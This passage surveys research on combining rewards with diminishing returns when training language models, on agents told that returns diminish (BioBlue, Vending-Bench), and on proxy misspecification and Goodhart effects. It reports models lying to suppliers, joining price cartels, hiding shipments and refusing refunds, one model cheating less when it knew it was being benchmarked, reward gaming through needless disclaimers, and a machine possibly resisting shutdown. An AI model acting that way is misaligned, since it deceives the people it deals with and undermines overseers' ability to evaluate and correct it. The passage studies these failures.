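Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The *Inada conditions* describe a good with diminishing returns whose first units are enormously valuable, like bread to someone who is starving. The resulting *Inada reward transformation* has a threshold τ, a penalty factor β for rewards below it, and a curvature above it, written here as ε because it is the same parameter as inequality aversion:

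$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\varepsilon}-1}{1-\varepsilon} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

When ε is 1, the upper part becomes log(r − τ + 1). Despite the name, the formula leaves out the condition about starvation, because the slope below the threshold is always β.

The researchers applied the transformation only to the harmlessness score. They tried 24 settings and chose ε = 1, β = 2 and τ = 0. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each. Both pairs sum to 1. After the transformation, the first pair sums to 4 − 6 = −2 and the second to about 0.9.

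Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as both the language model and the starting point for the two reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the outputs of the model trained on transformed rewards against those of a model trained on the plain sum. The model trained on transformed rewards won 75 percent of the untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness. But 55 percent of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34 percent of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11 percent.

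The model trained on the plain sum had some odd habits. For example, it ended a reply about hot dog toppings by saying that it was not a doctor. Such disclaimers had raised its harmlessness reward.

To find out which part of the formula mattered, Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the curvature and the extra penalty in turn:

| Version | Curvature ε | Penalty β | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
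|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen setting | 1 | 2 | 75% | 52% |
| No curvature above the threshold | 0 | 2 | 65% | 60% |
| No extra penalty below it | 1 | 1 | 88% | 7% |

Removing the curvature lowered the win rate on harmlessness by 10 points and raised the win rate on helpfulness by 8, so their average fell only from 63.5 to 62.5 percent. If ties count as half a win, the version without curvature is slightly ahead, at 58 percent against 56.5.

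Diminishing returns above the threshold therefore seem to contribute little to the gain. Without them, the function is two straight lines, with a point of harmlessness counting double below the threshold. This function is still concave, but very simple, and extra harmlessness above the threshold always counts for at least as much as it does in the plain sum.

Without the extra penalty, helpfulness collapsed because the model kept avoiding questions. In that version, a point of harmlessness never counts for more than it does in the plain sum, and above the threshold it counts for less, so one would expect the model to be more willing to answer. The formula's shape doesn't explain this result, so something else about the training probably does.

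The paper's appendix gives a further reason for doubt, since its results suggest that differences of 10 points between versions could be accidents of training. With β = 1 and no curvature, the formula only subtracts τ from every reward, which shouldn't change the ideal model. But on the validation data, the four runs of this kind won 48 to 68 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 50 to 65 percent of helpfulness comparisons. The reported margin of error is only about 1 point, roughly what 2,000 test prompts would give without any variation between training runs.

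The researchers also tested only one plain sum, which gave the two raw rewards equal weight, so a different weighting might have done as well as the transformation. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) presented the same results at a workshop, in a paper with the same title. They still had results only for the two-billion-parameter model and left open whether the benefit would hold for larger models.

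### The p-norm, and averages over responses

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a formula that covers the whole range from the plain sum to the lowest level:

$$\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. This *p-norm* is a weighted version of Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, with $p = 1 - \varepsilon$.

The formula requires non-negative rewards, but reward-model scores are often negative. Xiong and Singh replaced negative rewards with zero and trained on the result, which worked badly. They suggest that training stalled because improving a response from −3 to −1 left its reward at zero.

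Their own method avoids this by applying the formula to each quality's average reward, minus the drift penalty. People choose a target level c, and the method searches for a model whose p-norm reaches it. It starts with one trained model for each quality, blends them using linear weights, and measures the average rewards. Then it shifts the weights towards whatever would bring the averages closest to the target, and repeats.

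The method can use linear weights because it applies the concave formula to average rewards. A developer could get any average between those of two models by choosing between them at random. The frontier of average rewards therefore never curves inward, so every point on it is optimal, or tied for optimal, under some linear weights, and the concave formula determines which weights to use.

In tests on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, with p = 0.5 and equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the method finished 0.015 from its target, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two linear methods. For harmlessness and humour, it had almost no advantage, finishing 0.720 from the target while the better linear method finished 0.723 away. These comparisons favour the new method because only it was designed to reach the target. Xiong and Singh also tried to raise the lower of two rewards as far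 as possible. Their method beat an existing one for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for harmlessness and humour the lower of its two rewards was 1.10, compared with 1.15 for the existing method.

Scoring averages is risky when one goal is safety, because a model could give dangerous answers to some users and useless refusals to others and still look balanced on average. The log-sigmoid avoids this because it applies to each response (*ex post*).

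### Checklists and products

By 2026, many developers were training models with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that another language model checks one by one. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), developers still add up or average the scores by default. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the familiar drawback that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

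*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deals with this by marking some criteria as essential. If a response scores below half on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward is zero. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum. This is a stricter "and" than the log-sigmoid, but a response that fails one essential criterion gets the same zero as one that fails them all, so the model isn't rewarded for getting closer to passing.

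Other work changes the scale of each reward and leaves the sum linear. A common training method, GRPO, draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the group's spread. If developers add up several rewards first, the one that varies most has the most influence. *GDPO* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, normalizes each reward separately before combining them and reports better results in every setting tested.

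Changing a reward's unit or zero has no effect in *GDPO*. No fixed smooth rule can achieve this without ignoring all but one goal. *GDPO* can, because its exchange rates between goals depend on the group of responses being scored. For example, one very harmful response widens the spread of harmlessness scores in its group, so differences in harmlessness among the other responses count for less.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used an "and" to train a much larger model, GPT-5, on safety-related prompts. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A severe violation brings the reward to zero, however helpful the response is. When the model can't safely do what the user asks, it can still earn a high reward by explaining why and suggesting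 safe alternatives.

The product ranks individual responses exactly as a sum of logarithms would, but training on it can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a model can answer some kind of prompt with a helpfulness score of 1, but 5 percent of its answers would score 0.01 for safety and the rest would score 1. It could instead answer more cautiously, always scoring 1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. Training on the product favours the risky policy, whose average product is about 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the cautious one. Training on the sum of logarithms favours the cautious policy, whose average is −0.11, compared with −0.23 for the risky one.

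Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare this training with OpenAI's earlier method, which taught models either to comply or to refuse. In a controlled experiment, the new method made responses safer when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and left safety about the same otherwise. It also made the safe responses more helpful. A comparison of GPT-5 with the older model o3 showed a similar pattern. Multiplying the scores works in a large model, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than adding them, because the earlier method differed in other ways too.

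### Who decides what is enough

With the log-sigmoid, the reference value largely determines which qualities training improves. When a response's harmlessness score equals the reference, a small increase in the raw score raises the transformed reward by about 0.5 per point. If the developer raises the reference by 2 points, that rate becomes about 0.9, and if they lower it by 2 points, about 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore use references instead of weights. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner, which shifts training to the others.

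When they trained for harmlessness alone, their reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". This treats a refusal as harmless enough, which is reasonable when someone asks for help building a bomb but not when someone asks what to do about an overdose. For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile. The standard for "helpful enough" therefore depends on how good the starting model is, and a bad answer could meet it on a topic where most of that model's answers are wrong.

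They chose lower references when combining the two qualities. They used the median for both when picking the best of many responses, and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in training. They matched these references to the weights that had worked best for the plain sum, and said the references were probably not optimal.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it more principled to find a threshold by experiment. They kept the setting with the highest win rates as judged by a language model, so in practice that model's judgments determined the threshold. Their choice of zero also has no fixed meaning, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

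*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* proposes setting limits on scores separately for each group of responses. The method finds a typical low score and a typical high score within the group and removes whatever lies beyond them. The score that counts as high rises as the model improves, so the rewards never level off permanently.

OpenAI defines what is safe in a written policy for each kind of content. For help with wrongdoing, the company changed the test from whether the user asked for instructions to whether the response would make harm materially easier. People can read and dispute a written rule more easily than a percentile or a setting found by trial and error, though the developer still decides where to draw the line.

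Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a way to postpone part of the choice of aggregation rule. Developers prepare a small set of models that includes one close to the best for each of a wide range of rules. People can then compare how the models behave before they commit to a rule.

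## Language-model agents told that returns diminish

Transforming a reward changes what a model learns in training, but people who use the finished model can only tell it that returns diminish and rely on it to act accordingly. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well this works. They did most of the research at a hackathon in January and February 2025, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small and now outdated models.

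They wrote four text-only tasks. At each step, the model reads a few numbers about its situation, replies with one or two whole numbers, and then reads its reward. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

| Task | What good play requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both often pushed one level far too high |
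| Renewable food | Harvest without stunting regrowth | One model took too little, the other too much |
| Two harvests | Divide ten units a step between two resources with diminishing returns | Both often ended up harvesting only one resource |

The rewards had diminishing returns in the last task and penalized both shortage and surplus in the target tasks. In reinforcement learning, rewards like these would gradually change the agent. Here they were only added to the conversation as text, and the model had to interpret them itself.

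### One run, step by step

In one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attempts at the two-harvest task, the totals started at 110 and 120. For the first few steps, the model divided its ten units fairly evenly. It then harvested 5, 6, 7 and 8 units of the first resource, which was reasonable because that resource was behind. After seven steps the totals were 149 and 151, so the obvious next move was about five units of each. But the model harvested 9 and 1 three times in a row, then 10 and 0 for the remaining 90 steps. It finished with 1,076 and 154.

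An even split would have given 615 of each, for the same total of 1,230, so a plain sum would score the two results equally. The model also harvested its full ten units at every step, so this run counts as a failure only under a score with diminishing returns.

The size of the failure depends on how sharply returns diminish. The paper says that returns diminish but gives no formula, so the logarithm is only an illustration here. With logarithms, Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent is the square root of 1,076 × 154, or about 407, and the index is 0.34. The model would therefore have scored just as well with a final total about a third smaller, divided evenly. The index would be 0.17 at ε = 1/2 and 0.56 at ε = 2. Leaving out the 230 units the model started with, and counting only what it harvested, would raise the logarithmic index from 0.34 to 0.64.

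| Model | Hint to balance | Final totals | Equivalent (logarithms) | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 1,076 and 154 | 407 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 125 and 1,105 | 372 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | 659 and 571 | 613 | 0.003 |

At first, the model would have had little warning from its rewards. Under the logarithmic score, it gained 0.055 points the first time it harvested 10 and 0, and it could have gained 0.063 by putting all ten units into the other resource. By the last step it was gaining 0.009, while the other resource would still have added 0.063. It also had plenty of time to change course, because until step 53 it could still have finished with 615 of each.

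### Too much of one thing

The two-target task produced a more extreme result. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second level 287 units above its target by step 28. It then raised its dose of that resource from 10 units to 325, 5 at a time with a few interruptions. At step 99 the level was 10,984 units above target.

The first level stayed within 10 units of its target at every step the paper prints, so this run shows excess, not fixation. The paper says that the models neglected the other goal in this task. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, says only that this sometimes happened, which fits the printed runs better.

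A model that responded to its rewards should have stopped, because a target-range score falls with every unit above the target. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, notes that the rewards turned negative and the model did not respond to them. Recoveries were rare. In another trial, GPT-4o mini was 48 units above the second target at step 62 and limited its consumption until it was only 31 above. It then consumed 5 units at every step and finished 131 above.

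### What the hint added

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran the two-harvest task with two versions of the instructions. In both, they told the model that the more it had collected of a resource, the less reward each further harvest would bring. In the second, they added that balancing the totals was therefore beneficial.

The extra sentence adds no information about the rewards, but it helped. According to the project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded with the hint and failed without it. GPT-4o mini sometimes failed even with the hint. In the trial shown in the table above, it started with 5 units of each resource and then gave the first one 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, although that resource was behind from the start.

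In the joke experiment, asking people how many jokes they wanted had a similar effect.

It is hard to say how large the hint's effect was, because the paper doesn't count the failed trials. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not to rank models. A 2026 revision of *BioBlue* says the failures emerge "reliably" after a period of competent play, while their post says some trials went well to the end. With ten trials per condition, even an exact count would leave a lot of doubt. If a model failed in five of the ten, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

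### Why the models collapsed

The 2026 revision favours the explanation that the models were imitating themselves. A language model produces text that fits the text before it, and after a few steps much of that text is its own moves. The runs above look a lot like this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and GPT-4o mini's 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 could both come from a model counting without regard to the totals.

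But the models could also see their own past moves in the one-target task, where they mostly did well, so the revision does not explain why they did badly only in the tasks with several goals. Pihlakas has proposed showing the model only the latest state. This is a good test because the latest totals contain everything the model needs to choose the best move. If it plays well without the history, then seeing the history caused the poor play.

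Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that language models treat one goal as a substitute for another because developers train them on linear sums of rewards. I find this explanation of these runs less convincing.

A plain sum is the same however the ten units are divided, so it would allow the collapse but not cause it, and it doesn't explain why a model would play evenly first and collapse later. Testing the idea would require running the same task on two models that differ only in whether their training rewards had diminishing returns.

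They also suggest that long, repetitive tasks push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, somewhat like stress or boredom in people. This is a guess, because they didn't measure anything inside the models.

A simpler possibility is that these models were weak. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models can carry out more steps of a long task. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested groups of simulated agents that shared a resource such as a fishery. The small model Llama-3-8B never kept the resource going past the first month. Larger models such as GPT-4o did better, though none succeeded in every run. The BioBlue instructions also required answers containing only numbers, so the models couldn't reason in writing before they answered.

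Weakness and self-imitation could both be at work, since a weaker model may be more easily distracted by its own history. Both explanations fit the results better than an overriding preference for one resource. Pihlakas and colleagues point out that runs could collapse onto either resource, so averaging over trials hides the collapse. Averaging the two collapsed runs in the table gives about 600 for one resource and 630 for the other, which looks almost perfectly balanced.

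In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate AI errors into a systematic part and a random part to ask whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by acting incoherently. The BioBlue errors look systematic within a trial, because the model makes the same mistake 90 times, but more random across trials, because the resource it favours changes.

### A vending machine with one goal

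Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives them the single goal of making money from a simulated vending machine. In the first version of this test, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents often broke down before they could over-optimize anything. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its stock had arrived when it hadn't, failed to fill the machine, and announced that the business had closed. It then sent an urgent complaint about the fees it was still paying.

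The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts the agent with $500 and runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and customers can demand refunds. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

By 2026, the leading models could run the business for the whole year, and Andon Labs had turned to how they made their money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these results from September:

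| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other agents |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
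| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its own supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price.

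Dishonesty doesn't explain who earned the most, though, because GPT-6 Astra came first without lying. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported that a Claude model behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. With so few models, and so many other differences between them, these results can't show how honesty affects earnings.

With a single goal and no uncertainty, diminishing returns don't change which option is best, so applying them to money would not have made the agents more honest. The score needs a second goal, such as paying valid claims. Suppose the agent has $10,000 and 100 customers have valid claims for $3 each. If the score is dollars plus the number of claims paid, each refund lowers it by 2 points, so the agent pays none. If the score is the sum of the two logarithms, the agent pays all 100. But it would also pay them all under a plain sum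 that gave each claim a weight above 3, so a second goal with enough weight is sufficient here, without diminishing returns.

Andon Labs' newest test uses real money and turns some of these standards into rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses under rules that required easy refunds and banned cold outreach. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten every model.

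### Stated and pursued scores

An agent's *stated score* is the one in its instructions. Its *pursued score*, if it has one, is the score that predicts what it does, including when its circumstances change. The two were nearly the same for the simulated agents in the grid worlds, because the program calculated the concave score and picked the action with the highest result, whereas a language model only reads a description of the score.

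In BioBlue, the stated score was concave, but the models' choices stopped following it. In Vending-Bench, most of the models followed the stated score closely, and the problem was that the score left out everyone the agent dealt with. GPT-6 Astra may have been honest because it gave weight to something the instructions didn't mention, or only because it found better ways to make money. We can't tell which from its final balance.

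We can test whether an agent is pursuing a score by changing its situation. For example, an agent could start the two-harvest task with 1,076 of the first resource and 154 of the second. If it is pursuing a score with the same diminishing returns on both, it should harvest only the second for 92 steps. If it keeps harvesting the first, it is pursuing something else or nothing in particular.

Agents can also behave differently when their instructions change but their scoring does not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task. But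 the line did not change how to score well, so Fable 5.2 must have been responding to more than the stated score.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may also become too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of Fable 5.2 on the vending machine task in November. The model recognized the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that customer complaints were part of it. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished twelfth. Nobody has shown that the suspicion caused the timid trading, but the agent had been told to maximize its balance and clearly wasn't doing so.

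Writing a concave score into the instructions is therefore not enough to make an agent follow it. Telling the agent the resulting policy works better, as the hint to balance did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training can directly change the score an agent pursues, though the attempts to make models risk-averse had only partial success. For a task as simple as the two harvests, the most dependable method is to have an ordinary program, instead of the model, give the next units to whichever total is lower. A shopkeeper could do the same with profit and refunds, but would first have to choose a measure of how well the shop treats its customers.

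## When a goal is missing or badly measured

A shopkeeper who balances profit against refunds may still have forgotten the staff. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens to a forgotten goal. In their model, a person cares about several goals and has a machine to pursue them, but can describe only some of them to the machine. The model has four parts:

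- a true value, which rises whenever any goal level rises;
- a proxy, which depends only on the listed goals and rises with each of them;
- a limit on resources, with every goal using some up;
- a floor for each goal, below which it cannot fall.

The machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow. In the paper's example, a company that recommends content cares equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of its community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The company lists only the first two goals because the others are harder to measure.

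Suppose the levels start at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and no level can go below zero. As the machine shifts resources to the listed goals, the levels can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the total is 20. But they end at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the total is 14.1 and the company is worse off than at the start. The proxy has meanwhile risen from 2 to 14.1.

### Why balance doesn't protect an unlisted goal

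Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unlisted goal is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the machine could lower an unlisted goal slightly and spend the freed resources on a listed goal. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This argument needs only a proxy that rises with each listed goal. Square roots and logarithms qualify as well as a plain sum does.

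Suppose twelve units are divided among three goals, a, b and c. The true value is ln a + ln b + ln c, and c can't fall below 0.1. The best split is (4, 4, 4), which scores 4.16. A machine that maximizes ln a + ln b, leaving out c, chooses (5.95, 5.95, 0.1). This balances a and b, but the true score is 1.26. If the machine had maximized a + b instead, it might also have neglected a or b. The concave proxy therefore keeps the machine from fixating on one of the goals it includes, but doesn't protect c.

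Balance can protect an unlisted goal by accident. In the ten-hour example, suppose each hour of work damages a friendship that nobody listed as a goal. The plain sum leads to ten hours of work and the logarithmic rule to only five, so the logarithmic rule is better for the friendship. If solitary rest damaged the friendship instead, the logarithmic rule would be worse for it.

### How diminishing returns make neglect costly

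Leaving an unlisted goal at its floor isn't always harmful. The second theorem describes when the harm has no limit. It concerns the states that are achievable with the available resources and have a true value of at least u. For every u, the set of these states must be *compact*, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Going far enough in any direction must therefore either exhaust the resources or bring the true value below u.

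If this condition holds and an unlisted goal has a low enough floor, then maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value to u or lower, however low u is. Some state has the highest proxy among those whose true value is at least u. Because the floor is low, the unlisted goal can be lowered slightly from that state, and the resources this frees can be used to raise a listed goal. The proxy is then higher than in any state whose true value is at least u, so a machine that keeps raising the proxy must end up with a true value below u.

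The converse also holds. If the condition fails, a machine can maximize some incomplete proxy while the true value keeps returning to at least a fixed level.

Diminishing returns in the *true* value help to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a goal's *sensitivity* as the true value it adds per unit of resources. They show that the set is compact if value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each goal, the cost of a further unit never approaches zero, and, as each goal rises, its sensitivity never increases and eventually approaches zero. Each further unit of resources moved from the unlisted goal to the listed ones then adds less and less true value, while the loss from the unlisted goal is at least as large as for the previous unit.

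The twelve-unit example shows how much this matters. The table keeps the machine's choice at (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) and gives its equally distributed equivalent, which is 4 for the even split, as the curvature of the true value changes.

| Inequality aversion (ε) of the true value | Equivalent of (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) | Loss compared with (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 62% |
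| 2 | 0.3 | 93% |

If the person valued a plain sum, forgetting c would do no harm here. So an incomplete list of goals can do the most harm to the people with the best reason to use a concave rule.

A machine may care a little about unlisted goals if training has given it some of the person's values. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that gives part of its weight to what its evaluators measure and the rest to what the evaluators actually want, with diminishing returns to effort in every dimension of quality. They prove that the agent still usually puts less effort into an unmeasured dimension than would be best, and never puts in more.

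With their weights in the twelve-unit example, an agent that is half driven by the measured goals gives c 2.4 units, and the true score is 4.01. At 90 percent, c gets 0.57 units and the score falls to 2.93. The harm therefore depends heavily on how much the agent is also driven by the person's values, which the theorem does not specify.

Wang and Huang also argue that the list gets harder to complete as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, ten tools add at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred add at least 5,050.

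### A dispute about the condition

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that it is too weak to show that anyone ends up worse off, because the floors may be high. In the earlier example with happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness alone leads to (4.25, 0). Someone who started at (3, 3) ends up worse off, but someone who started at (2, 2) gains slightly, and the condition holds in both cases.

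The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any true value with a lower limit. If we pass the sum of happiness and beauty through a sigmoid, every state keeps its rank and the machine still goes to the same bad corner. But the value can no longer fall below zero, so the condition fails.

Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unlisted goal is above its floor. The first theorem then implies that maximizing the proxy does not reach the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some unlisted goal is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that goal at its floor is worse than the present one. If both hold, maximizing the proxy leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

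In the twelve-unit example, no state with c at 0.1 scores more than 1.26. Someone who starts at (2, 2, 8), with a score of 3.47, meets both conditions and should not let the machine finish. Someone who starts with half a unit of each goal, with a score of −2.08, meets only the first condition. They gain from optimizing the incomplete proxy, though less than they could have.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the machine's final state already follows from the first theorem. But people can check the condition without measuring value on a scale, by asking whether they would rather keep things as they are than have as little as possible of this goal and the most of everything else. Both of Neth's conditions concern only the final state, not how soon the harm begins.

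### Limiting the machine, or correcting it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the machine hold every unlisted goal at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For example, a machine that starts at (1, 3, 8), which scores 3.18, and must leave c at 8 moves to (2, 2, 8), which scores 3.47. However, it is hard to tell a machine to preserve things that nobody has listed.

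A cruder way to limit the machine's impact is to subtract a penalty for every unit it uses, like the resource penalty discussed earlier. If the machine maximizes ln a + ln b minus 0.25 for each unit, it stops at 4 units each for a and b and leaves 4 for c. The concave score does help here, because a machine maximizing a plain sum with the same penalty would use every unit. But if the penalty is 0.15, the machine uses every unit even with the concave score, and the right penalty depends on how much a unit would contribute to the goal that nobody listed.

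The second remedy is to let a person update the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the machine can wreck an unlisted goal for a tiny gain on a listed one, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine wastes no resources. If the proxy then lists the most sensitive goals, small improvements in the proxy are also true improvements, and the person can revise the list before further optimization stops helping.

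Combining the remedies works best. At each stage the person lists only the most and least sensitive goals, and the machine holds the others fixed. From (1, 3, 8), the machine first balances a and c, which gives (4.5, 3, 4.5) and a score of 4.11. Then it balances a and b, which gives (3.75, 3.75, 4.5) and raises the score to 4.15. Continuing in this way leads to (4, 4, 4). The proof that these small corrections lead to the best state assumes that the true value is concave, which is also what makes neglecting a goal harmful.

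Neth objects that anyone who could measure every goal and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse overall. People build the best proxy they can, let the machine pursue it, stop the machine when things get worse, and try to improve the proxy. If the machine started at (2, 2, 8), an attentive overseer would stop it soon after it passed (4, 4, 4).

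*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this approach by proving that, under general conditions, optimizing a proxy harder either always helps, always harms, or switches between the two only once. An overseer who sees a decline after a period of improvement therefore has no reason to wait for a recovery. But as Neth acknowledges, the harm may appear late or have some other cause. The machine may also resist being switched off.

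### Readings that are too high

A goal can also be on the list but badly measured. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the causal variant, someone acts on something that merely accompanies the goal, and in the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure. The regressional and extremal variants are most relevant to the shape of the score.

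The *regressional* effect arises because a reading is the true level plus an error, so the highest readings tend to have errors that raise them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate the size of the effect when true levels and errors are normally distributed. If the two are independent and true levels have three times the variance of the errors, the true level is about three quarters of a very high reading. Choosing the highest reading is still the best policy, but the result will fall short of the reading.

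If the same share of every reading's excess over the average is real, the correction for measurement error is to multiply that excess by the share. This gives less weight to goals with unreliable measures, but it is not a reason for diminishing returns.

In the *extremal* effect, the usual relation between reading and goal no longer holds at unusual values. Suppose true levels and errors both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one reading in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 100. The best estimate of the true level is 1.0 for a reading of 2 and 2.0 for a reading of 4. But it falls to 1.4 for a reading of 6 and to almost zero for a reading of 8, because a reading that high probably contains one of the large errors.

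An ideal score would therefore rise with the reading up to a point and then fall. A concave score that keeps rising is only a rough substitute, because it still ranks a reading of 8 above a reading of 4.

### Why huge values favour lopsided options

Rare huge values change which options look best, even when those values are real. In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, niplav (2024) imagines scoring ways of helping wild animals on popularity and effectiveness. If both scores follow a bell curve, the Pareto frontier bulges outwards and a compromise does well on both. If both are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, a few options have enormous scores. The frontier then curves inwards, and it is better to choose an option that scores extremely well on one measure than to compromise.

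For example, if popularity and effectiveness are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a lopsided option at (3, 0) is as rare as a compromise at (2.1, 2.1). The compromise has the higher plain sum, 4.2 to 3. If the real scores are the exponentials of these numbers, the lopsided option becomes (20.1, 1) and the compromise (8.3, 8.3), so the lopsided option has the higher plain sum, 21.1 to 16.7.

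Taking logarithms turns the scores back into the original numbers, so the compromise wins again. A commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* notes more generally that a non-linear utility function can remove the fat tail. Taking square roots also makes the compromise win for these two options, but not if the search reaches rarer ones, such as (4, 0) and (2.8, 2.8) before taking exponentials.

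If the huge values are misreadings, a plain sum favours options because of their measurement errors. Suppose one option is accurately measured at 10 on both goals, and another has a true level of 1 on both, but an instrument fault inflates its first reading. The table shows how large that false reading must be for the second option to win.

| Score | False reading needed |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | More than 19 |
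| Square roots | More than 28 |
| Logarithms | More than 100 |
| ε = 2 | No reading is high enough |

Scores with an upper limit, such as the one with ε = 2, do best because a single reading can add only a limited amount. But the protection depends entirely on the bad option's low level on its other goal. If that level were also 10, any false reading above 10 would make the bad option win under all of these rules.

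### Heavy-tailed errors in training

Rare huge errors can also defeat the usual safeguard in training language models, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. It calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

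If rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little drift by occasionally producing a response with an enormous reward. The table shows two ways to raise the average by at least 10 points, with drift measured by KL divergence.

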